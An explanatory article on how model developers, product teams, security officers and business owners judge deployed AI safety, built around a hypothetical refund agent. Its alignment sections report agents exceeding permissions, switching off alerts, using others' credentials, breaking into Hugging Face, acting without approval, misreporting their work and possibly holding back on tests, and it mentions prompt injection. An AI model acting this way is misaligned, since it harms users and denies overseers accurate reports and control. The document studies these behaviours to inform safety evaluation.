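# How developers, security teams and business owners judge the safety of a deployed AI system

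## Deployed AI systems and the people who judge them

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, together with the software, tools, data, permissions and people around it. Companies run such systems to answer customers, write code and move money. Usually several people have to judge whether each system is safe to run. They come from different departments, and sometimes different companies, and they often disagree. They disagree partly about facts, such as how often the system makes mistakes, and partly because they mean different things by "the system", "risk" and "safe".

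### Models, systems and agents

The model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. It is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot look up an order or send an email. In its published answers to questions about the AI Act (the EU's main law on AI), the European Commission treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. By that test, even a model with only a chat window counts as a system.

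An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited human direction. EU law does not define the word, and people use it loosely, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a fair idea of an agent's parts. An agent has a model that can plan, instructions in ordinary language that set its role, tools, and often a memory. It exchanges messages with tools and other agents through standard formats. Controls limit the agent, and logs record what it did.

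A tool is a piece of software through which the model can act on something outside itself, such as a database or a payment service. The model produces a line of text that names a tool and supplies the details, such as "refund order 4417, $60". Ordinary software around the model reads the line, calls the tool and passes the result back to the model, which produces the next line. Only the surrounding software contacts the payment service, and it must prove that it is allowed to. It does this with a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets software act on another system. A credential's permissions are the actions it allows, such as reading a record, changing a record, or paying out up to a set sum.

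Instructions to a model do not change its permissions. A team can write "never refund more than $200" into the instructions, and the model will probably comply, but if its credential permits a $5,000 refund and the model requests one, the money goes out. IMDA therefore distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, since an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

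### A refund agent and its judges

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent handles 2,000 requests a day in six steps each, or 12,000 steps in total: it reads the customer's message, finds the customer's record, finds the order, checks the case against the refund policy, issues or refuses the refund, and writes a reply. The average refund is $60, so granting every request would cost the retailer $120,000 a day. The agent's payment credential lets it refund any amount, and its database credential lets it read every customer record, although each request concerns only one customer and, on average, $60.

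People tend to speak of "the developers" of such an agent as if they were one group, and this causes a good deal of confusion. Model developers are organisations that train general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. They supply the same model to a great many customers and have probably never heard of this retailer, so they study what the model can do and how it behaves across all those uses. Product developers are the team that built the refund agent on top of the model, whether they work for the retailer or for a supplier. They study this one agent doing this one job. (One organisation can be both, if it trains a model and also builds products on it.)

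In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on models that others have trained, surveyed 86 practitioners and compared the answers with 874 incidents from a public database. The developers' concerns were about data, model behaviour and misuse. They were highly aware of possible failures, but their practice was often inadequate at the early stages, including the choice of model, when they depend on what the model developer has found and documented. Gao and colleagues suspect that product and model developers approach harms differently because of a gap in knowledge, but they started from this premise and did not test it, since they studied only product developers.

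Two further groups judge the refund agent. Security officers are responsible for protecting the retailer's systems and data; the most senior of them is the chief information security officer, or CISO. The business owner is the manager or executive who decides that the retailer will use an agent for refunds and who is accountable for the result, perhaps the head of customer service. (IMDA divides duties inside a company along roughly these lines, among decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams.)

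### Risk and residual risk

All four groups talk about risk, and formally they share a definition. The AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. IMDA uses the same two components but calls them likelihood and impact. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) distinguish risk from two terms often used in its place: a hazard is a source of possible harm, and a harm is the bad outcome itself. For the refund agent, the unlimited payment credential is a hazard, money in the wrong account is a harm, and the risk is a judgement about how likely the credential is to lead to that harm and how much money would be involved.

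People who share a definition of risk can still judge the same system differently, as some made-up rates show. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day and wrongly pays one in a hundred. Those 20 wrong refunds cost $1,200 a day. Suppose also that about once in a thousand days someone steals the payment credential and takes $1.2 million, which also averages $1,200 a day. The two risks are equal when likelihood is multiplied by severity, but a manager can't budget for a sudden loss of $1.2 million the way they can for regular wrong refunds. A week's trial of 14,000 requests would turn up about 140 wrong refunds and almost certainly no theft, so someone who relies on trials will notice the wrong refunds, while someone who reads through lists of permissions will notice the risk of theft.

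In IMDA's guidance, access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse raise the impact of an agent's errors, while greater autonomy and more complex tasks raise their likelihood. Contact with outside systems raises both, because the agent can harm those systems or leak data to them and is also easier to attack.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If the retailer replaced the payment credential with one that limits each refund to $200, a thief would need 6,000 payments to take $1.2 million, and somebody might notice. Nearly all of the 20 wrong refunds a day would still go through, because they fall under the limit. IMDA warns that some risk will always remain and that the organisation has to decide whether it can accept that amount. The retailer can't make this decision from test results alone, because it depends on what the retailer is willing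 to lose and for what benefit.

### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws the usual distinction between AI safety, which is about avoiding unintended harm, and AI security, which is about withstanding deliberate attack. It gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the recipient can tell whether noise has garbled it. But an attacker who rewrites the message can also compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against her. Similarly, testing the refund agent on thousands of ordinary requests will help the team reduce honest mistakes, but they will learn little about how it handles a customer who sets out to fool it.

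Usage is less consistent than this. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines safety as ethical, reliable and fair behaviour in line with human values, and puts accountability under security. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. Engineers in older industries mean something much narrower. Gao and colleagues cite IEC 61508, an international standard that defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or damage to health. By that definition a refund agent could hardly be unsafe, though UL 3115, a newer outline for testing AI products, does cover purely digital ones, including customer service applications. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government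 and research, lists harmonised terminology among the field's needs.

Some cases would be hard to classify even with agreed definitions. Jyoti Mann reported in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (The Information, 2026) that a software engineer at Meta had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. The agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the employee who had asked the question followed the agent's flawed advice and so exposed a large amount of data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and said that no one had mishandled user data.

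Neither account mentions an attacker, so under the definitions of Lin and colleagues this was a safety failure. But it resulted in unauthorised access to data, which security teams exist to prevent, and it set off a security alert. One could also call it an ordinary human mistake with an agent involved earlier, because a person made the change that exposed the data.

Suppose the refund agent's reply to one customer includes another customer's home address. The agent may have mixed up two records or failed to recognise the address as sensitive, or the customer may have hidden text in the message that steered the agent into revealing it, a trick known as prompt injection. Either way, the address leaked through the same database credential. The retailer can't classify the leak as a safety or security problem without knowing what the customer intended, and often it will not know. Lin and colleagues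 accept that the categories overlap, since an attack can cause a safety failure and a safety flaw can give an attacker an opening. Their distinction is useful for choosing defences, but it does not seem to help much in deciding which department should own a problem.

### Why the groups can miss each other

Such differences do more damage when people don't notice them, and a much-cited study of office software suggests that they may not. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993), a working paper published in a journal the following year, describes a consulting firm with more than 10,000 employees under the pseudonym Alpha. In 1991 Alpha was installing Lotus Notes, a program for sharing mail, documents and discussions. The study followed one office for five months and drew on 91 interviews, 32 with the firm's technologists and 59 with the consultants and administrators who were to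 use the program.

They define a technological frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to understand a technology. Members of a group tend to share a frame and rarely examine it. At Alpha, the chief information officer expected Notes to change the firm's culture. He had it installed without a pilot and measured success by the number of users, servers and databases. Many consultants did not know what Notes was, and one asked whether it was a new version of a spreadsheet program. They judged it by whether it would bring in fees and used it mostly for email.

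The two groups' views differed most on who could see the data. The chief information officer believed that Notes raised no new issues, because client confidentiality was already part of the firm's culture. A senior technology manager had no sense that users cared about security. But the firm's principals, its most senior consultants, told the interviewer that they worried about who would have access to the databases. More junior consultants feared that colleagues would rely on errors in what they had written.

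Orlikowski and Gash call such a mismatch incongruence, and they expect it to cause trouble whenever an organisation takes up a new technology. Their evidence is limited to one firm, one program and the first few months of use, and they found a difference between only two groups. They had thought that managers might have a frame of their own, centred on strategy and financial returns, but Alpha's managers saw Notes much as the other consultants did. The study therefore supports the general idea of incongruence better than it supports any particular account of how four groups differ.

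A rival explanation is that people's interests differ and shape their assumptions. Alpha often assessed its technologists on whether the technology worked, which would give them reason to count servers whatever they believed about the business. Orlikowski and Gash allow for this, and advise managers to find out whether a mismatch comes from politics or from missing information, because the remedies differ.

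*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, has since restated the idea that technologists tend to judge a new artefact in isolation and by technical metrics, while users think of it as part of their existing practices.

Here, a framing is the set of assumptions a group uses to decide what counts as a problem and what counts as evidence. To a product developer, the fact that the refund agent handles 99 out of 100 requests correctly is evidence about safety. A security officer who has just read the permissions on the payment credential may consider the same figure irrelevant, and neither is mistaken.

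The model developer asks what serious harm the underlying model could do, or help its user do, if either tried. The product developer asks whether the agent handles 2,000 refunds a day correctly and within the policy. The security officer asks what the agent, or anyone who gained control of it, could read, take or change with its two credentials. The business owner asks who may authorise the agent to pay out the retailer's money, and who is responsible when a payment is wrong.

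## How model developers test for dangerous capabilities

Before they release a model, developers want to know the most harmful thing it could do, or help someone do, so that they can choose safeguards to match. They can't rely on correcting mistakes after release, as a retailer does when it finds 20 wrong refunds, changes its agent's instructions and checks whether there are fewer the next day. With an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, the first instance may already be a disaster.

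Developers also test for dangerous capabilities because they can't inspect everything their customers build. If experts doing their best can't get a model to break into a well-protected computer, customers almost certainly can't either, whatever their aims or methods. A finding of inability covers every use at once, which gives more assurance than any study of ordinary use could. The finding holds only until a more capable model arrives, as happened with cyberattacks at OpenAI in September 2026.

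A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm, or help someone do it, if it or its user tried. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. The approach goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies that twelve companies have since adopted, most of which set such thresholds.

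### From a route to harm to a release decision

Evaluators first describe who might cause harm, with what means, and by what steps. For a biological weapon, the person might be a science graduate with no laboratory experience, who would have to plan the work, obtain materials and carry out procedures that beginners usually get wrong. This helps evaluators find the steps at which such a person would fail today. They can ignore steps that anyone could complete with a search engine, since a model adds nothing there.

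Evaluators then choose tasks that represent the hard steps. In cybersecurity, the tasks can closely resemble real attacks, because an evaluator can put a real browser on an isolated machine and see whether the model takes control of it. In biology, evaluators will not make a weapon to test the model's advice, so they use substitutes, such as asking the model about faulty laboratory procedures or having experts grade its plans. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that a beginner with the model's help would succeed in the laboratory.

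Evaluators next try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They often switch off the safeguards, supply good tools and allow many attempts. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it even if it could do it easily, and a criminal who later got around the refusal would have the full ability. Repeated attempts matter because a model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

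Even careful elicitation can show that a model is able to do a task but not that it is unable to, because other evaluators with different tools or more time might have succeeded. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation will therefore tend to judge its models safer than they are. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, all addressed accountability but only seven addressed elicitation.

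Comparing the results with the threshold takes judgement, because developers write their thresholds in words and the tests produce percentages. If the evidence is unclear, a cautious developer can act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The developer then adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that watch for misuse, restrict some abilities to customers it has vetted, and guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards. The developer attacks its own safeguards to see whether they work, and its leaders decide whether the remaining risk is small enough for release.

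### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Earlier models had reached only High, the lower of the company's two thresholds.

OpenAI treats a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and turn them into working exploits of every severity. An exploit uses a flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants, and a hardened system is one whose owners have taken extra steps to protect it. The second condition is that the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish,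 given only a general goal.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that, with production safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. That is hard, but the threshold also requires the model to find the flaws, so even a perfect score could not show whether Astra met it. Later models cannot score higher than 100%, so ExploitBench can no longer measure progress.

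OpenAI's own, harder test used flaws in the Chrome browser and in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The flaws all became public between June and August 2026, after the 30 April knowledge cutoff that OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. It still ran code of its own choosing in 31.5% of attempts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

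The most telling results concern flaws that nobody had reported. GPT-6 Astra found two during testing and used them in its attacks. Experts who led further tests found that it could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combine exploits to run code outside the browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area meant to contain hostile web pages. These results match the first condition quite closely, but the condition refers to many systems and a browser is only one, so someone still had to judge how well the ability would carry over to others.

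OpenAI took some weeks to reach that judgement. In August it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence, and by then the company had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It did not declare the threshold met until September. Acting before that declaration makes sense if the worst case matters most, because a false alarm delays work by a few weeks, while a missed one might lead to attacks that nobody can undo.

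OpenAI then had to show that it could still release the model. OpenAI says the safeguards included encryption for stored copies of the model, stricter isolation, and monitoring of all sessions in which the model uses tools. The company also trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk. The public version will help a programmer check code for security flaws but will decline to write an exploit that demonstrates one.

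In November OpenAI released the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, along with a lighter, cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae reports that Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on the Chrome and V8 test and Sol in 50.5%, so even the cheaper model did much better than the flagship of two months before. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, one of which let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. However, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions, which it admits hampers some legitimate research and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

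Other testers did not all find the same jump. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while the UK's AI Security Institute places the new model at the frontier. In biology, the model scored slightly lower on OpenAI's own tests for the High threshold and slightly higher on those for Critical. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found gains and losses. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Whatever the cause, a developer that relied on a single set of tasks could easily have misjudged whether the model had crossed a threshold.

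thezvi also points out that OpenAI has no level above Critical. A model that has crossed the top threshold can become much more dangerous without setting off any further commitment.

### Three developers' frameworks

The three best-known developers each have their own policy on thresholds. OpenAI's current policy is the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. Anthropic's is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's is version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which appeared on 17 April. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI was still applying the old thresholds to new models.

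| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harms | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI that improves AI | Biological and chemical weapons; automated AI research; misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| What a threshold triggers | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A published account of the risk, and approval by senior leaders for large advances | Safeguards, and a documented safety case before wide release |
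| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them | The chief executive and chief science officer, with roles for the board and an outside trust | An internal governance body |

(A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.)

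Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, it must have them during development, even if it plans no release, because a model that can attack hardened systems is also dangerous inside the laboratory. OpenAI saw this danger directly in July, when some of its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The word "sufficiently" leaves much to the judgement of the people who apply the rule.

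Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. It introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February, saying that it had learned from the benefits and shortcomings of the earlier policy and wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out the threats, evidence and safeguards. It also keeps a roadmap of planned safety work and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should be required to do.

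In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticizes the change and calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic can alter the text whenever it likes, so on this view outsiders can only trust the company. The criticism seems fair, but a written argument has one advantage over a pass-or-fail threshold, because readers can challenge a particular step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its case on misalignment as numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Its limitations section concedes that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

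Google DeepMind keeps its critical capability levels, and in April it added "tracked" levels in some areas. The company says it goes beyond test scores and explicitly determines whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). It is less clear who decides this. The website ConductAtlas summarises the rule as approval by a designated internal body, and frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

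That complaint applies to some degree to all three companies. Each profits from releasing models and also judges whether its own models have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI declared its model Critical and slowed its training, which counts somewhat in its favor. But it released the model within weeks, and its own staff decided the safeguards were good enough.

### Ability and behaviour

The tests described so far measure what a model can do when someone deliberately tries to elicit a capability. Alignment tests measure what it tends to do during ordinary tasks, since a model that can cause harm won't necessarily do so.

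A test of ability measures the most a model can do, so one clear success may be enough, but a test of alignment estimates how often a model misbehaves across all the situations it might meet, which are too many to test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three partial solutions. The company gives models fixed sets of tasks built around known failures, such as exceeding their permissions or hiding an obstacle from the user. It also monitors models as they work inside the company, and uses other AI agents to search for conditions under which a model misbehaves.

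Each method catches things that the others miss. Monitoring found an agent that had switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat program, and it treated the alerts as messages. Probably nobody would have written a test for that in advance. The searching agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, and models that made up replacement records without telling the user. But monitoring covers only the work that people give the model, and in a fixed test the model may recognise the test and act differently.

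A model can do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities and well on tests of behaviour. GPT-6 Astra had the most dangerous capabilities of any OpenAI model to date, but it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. OpenAI adds that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

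Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The model had been due in October for ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex. News of the decision broke on 28 September (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It would also press ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

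Neither fault came from a lack of skill, since the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding what the company calls laziness, the habit of giving up when a task becomes awkward. Training a model to persist may also teach it to keep going when it should stop and ask. For example, a refund agent that can't find an order might give up and tell the customer to write again later, or it might search records it shouldn't open.

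OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest danger threshold and, a few weeks later, held back a related model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its conduct. These decisions are consistent, because safeguards such as refusals and vetting can keep a dangerous capability away from most users, whereas a tendency to exceed instructions would affect every customer in ordinary work. However, OpenAI's standard for conduct is less clear than its threshold for capability. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI apparently could accept that fault at one level but not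 at another, and outsiders can't tell where the limit is.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model has since had to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The reviewers consider the model's abilities together with its behaviour and the safeguards around it.

### What the tests mean for the refund agent

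Suppose the retailer's agent runs on GPT-6 Astra. The retailer learns from the ability tests that the model has the skills of a capable intruder, and that OpenAI has worked to stop customers from using those skills through a refund chat. The security officer may also conclude that anyone who gained control of the agent would have an expert attacker working inside the retailer's systems.

The robustness tests are closer to the agent's daily work. In OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection through third-party material, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. If 100 of the agent's 2,000 daily requests carried such an attack, and the attacks succeeded as often as in the tests, nearly four would succeed each day at the older rate and about one every five days at the newer rate. Real fraudsters may be better or worse at this than OpenAI's attacking program, so the rates are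 only a rough guide. The loss from each success would depend on the agent's credentials, which the model developer does not know.

These tests don't measure how often the agent misreads the retailer's refund policy. The developer chose tasks to represent epidemics and attacks on critical systems, or faults that might appear in anyone's work. A model could do well on all of them and still confuse a 30-day return period with a 60-day one.

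The tests also can't settle whether a particular payment was authorised. Suppose the agent refunds $900 for a damaged sofa. An ability test would show only that the model can operate a payment tool. An alignment test might show how often the model oversteps limits its user has set, but the agent's payment credential has no limit, so the software would allow the refund. Whether the agent had the authority to make it depends on the retailer's refund policy and any decision by the head of customer service about who must approve large payments, and the model developer has seen neither.

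## How product developers judge the agents they build

Product developers consider an agent safe if it keeps doing its task reliably once customers depend on it. The team behind the retailer's refund agent can change the instructions, the tools and the order of the steps, but not the model, which someone else trained. They can also watch how the agent handles real requests, so they judge the whole agent by how well it does its job.

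Product developers have good reason to hold this view. Refund mistakes happen every day, while most of the disasters that model developers test for will never arise in refund work. A customer who is wrongly refused a $60 refund loses that money whether or not a criminal was involved. The product team can also find such mistakes most easily, because it knows the refund policy and can read the agent's logs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

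### What worries developers at IBM

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All had worked on an agent that people use directly and had tried to reduce its risks. Seven built agents for customer support.

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. They described their product, picked the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight (such as fairness, accountability or reliability), and rated how relevant the risks listed under those three were. In the interview, which took about an hour, they recalled recent team discussions of these principles, ranked five risks by importance and explained their ranking. They then filled in a bow-tie diagram for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. A bow-tie diagram shows a risk's causes and consequences, with the safeguards against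 each.

The most common worry was model inaccuracy, which 19 of the 35 raised. Sixteen worried about actions that nobody could explain or trace afterwards, and 14 about leaks of confidential or personal information. Ten mentioned attacks on the tools and data the agent uses. Eight feared that the agent would break its own rules. Developers usually write these rules as instructions to the model, and one said that such constraints "are not really constraints".

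When ranking the risks, the developers mostly considered how each would affect the product. Fourteen asked whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how bad a failure in live use would be, and 11 whether it would break a law or regulation. Each developer ranked five risks, which the researchers had drawn at random from those that developer called relevant. Because the lists differed, the study can report the developers' reasons but not an overall ranking.

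Lee and colleagues think developers overlook some risks because of this focus on the product. The developers said little about job losses or users' privacy, although both were among the public's main concerns about AI in an earlier ten-country survey. The 14 who mentioned leaks seem to have been thinking mainly of company files and customer data that an agent might disclose.

Developers did not always fix the risks they cared about. Twenty-two said that safeguards added engineering costs, and 12 said that safeguards involved a trade-off with the agent's performance. Fifteen said they had limited responsibility for risks that belonged to other teams or fell outside what they saw as their job. One developer's agent depended on another team's tool, and that team did not prioritize a vulnerability in it.

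### How small errors add up

Seven of the developers worried about errors compounding as an agent works through a task. The refund agent takes six steps per request. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all six succeed 0.99^6 = 94.1% of the time, so about 117 of the 2,000 daily requests go wrong. At 99.9% per step, about 12 go wrong. To keep failures to 20 a day, each step would have to succeed about 99.83% of the time.

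This calculation assumes that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another, and that a single error spoils the request. At 99% there are 20 errors a day at each step, or 120 in all. These would spoil 120 requests if each error fell on a different request, but only 20 if every step failed on the same 20 confusing requests. The figure of 117 is therefore close to the worst case for steps of this quality.

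In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that errors on linked tasks are independent. They built chains of up to 20 linked tasks in simulated online services and ran 19 models on the single tasks and on the chains. Based on the single-task results, 41.4% of the 20-task chains would have succeeded if errors were independent, but 74.4% did. (Both figures leave out two services in which many of the longer chains were too hard for every model.) Part of the gap comes from the grader not rechecking every earlier task in a chain. The researchers think the rest reflects real ability, since a model that handles the start of a chain tends to handle the later tasks too.

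An agent could also reduce the total by noticing its own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found little sign of this in 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents. They had Claude read and label each run. The error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

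A sample of failures shows how an early error can go uncorrected. If the refund agent opens the wrong customer's record at the second step, it can carry out the remaining four steps correctly and still pay the wrong person. The sample can't show how often agents recover from such errors, because runs in which they recovered would have counted as successes.

### Testing for repeated success

A single successful trial shows that an agent can do a task, but the retailer needs an agent that does it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. The 98 retail tasks include returns, refunds and missing parcels. The agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a written policy and changes records in a database. Ordinary software then compares the database with the correct result, so the agent fails if it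 refunds the wrong order or makes a change nobody asked for.

| Model | Share of attempts that succeeded | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts | Tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 of 507 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 of 507 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 of 507 | 147 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost equal success rates on single attempts, but the number of tasks completed on every attempt was nearly twice as high for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra did worse than both on single attempts but was far more consistent than GPT-5.4. That pattern might be better for the refund agent, because a kind of request that always fails will show up in testing, and the team can send it to a person. A kind that fails one time in ten may pass several tests and then fail with a customer.

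Across 12 models, about 85% of the failed attempts ended with an ordinary closing message, and in about 81% the agent had also used a tool that changes records. A retailer that counted closed conversations as successes would miss nearly all of these failures.

The retailer can't assume that its own agent would fail at these rates, because the tasks are not a random sample of business work. The simulated customers were also always cooperative, and on 477 of the tasks the checks didn't cover what the agent told them. Wan and colleagues, who did check the final answer, found that in 77% of the failed runs on their 20-task chains, the agent made the right changes but gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated services. A refund agent with this fault would pay the right amount but send the customer an email that was wrong or incomplete.

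Real customers ask for the same type of task with different details. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ten versions of each type of task, with different records and values in each. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.7% of the time, but it handled all ten versions of only 40.6% of the task types.

Rabanser and colleagues treat repeated success as one part of reliability. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail and asked the agents to rate their confidence in their work. Most models performed well when tools failed, but many did worse with reworded instructions. Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

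Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, so the score means little without the success rate. They keep safety violations out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare, severe mistake.

They suggest that companies set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to live use, with stricter requirements where nobody checks its work. High standards take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 goes wrong, the retailer would need about 3,000 representative test requests in a row without an error (0.999^3000 is about 5%), and someone would have to check each result.

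Few teams seem to test their agents thoroughly. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) and surveyed practitioners with 86 systems in live use or pilots. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. In the survey, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, although only 31 respondents answered that question. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI companies linked to a start-up accelerator. Three had structured test sets that ran automatically, and seven had no explicit criteria.

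A good test result can also go out of date when the model developer releases an update. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), builders of software-engineering agents name instability after model updates as one of their main difficulties. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break its agent.

### Safer agents with less freedom

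Developers who can't fully test an agent can still give it fewer ways to go wrong. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers had fixed some of their agent's actions or responses in advance. Eight had restricted its tools or how it could use them, seven had people confirm or revise its actions, and five had given it easier problems. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent because an agent would be more adaptable, but had turned the agent into a "predefined workflow" by the time of the interview.

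Lee and colleagues' central finding is that developers reduce an agent's risks by removing the autonomy that made it useful. One developer said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

The finding comes from a single company that has an AI ethics board and its own governance software. The researchers also chose people who had already dealt with the risks of agents, so other developers may think about those risks less. They counted how many people brought up a subject, not how often the problem occurred, and the developers were describing their own safeguards. However, Pan and colleagues found much the same habit in a wider sample. Sixteen of their 20 teams used structured workflows, and 68% of the deployed agents in their survey took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The answers date from April to November 2025, and teams may allow today's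 more capable models more freedom.

How much a developer gives up by restricting an agent probably depends on the task. A research assistant needs freedom to follow unexpected leads, but the refund agent takes the same six steps every time, so its developers could set the order in advance and lose very little. Some safeguards barely restrict the agent's choices. Fourteen of the IBM developers had added checks on the agent's results or actions, and 13 had made its behaviour more visible to users, for example by showing its sources.

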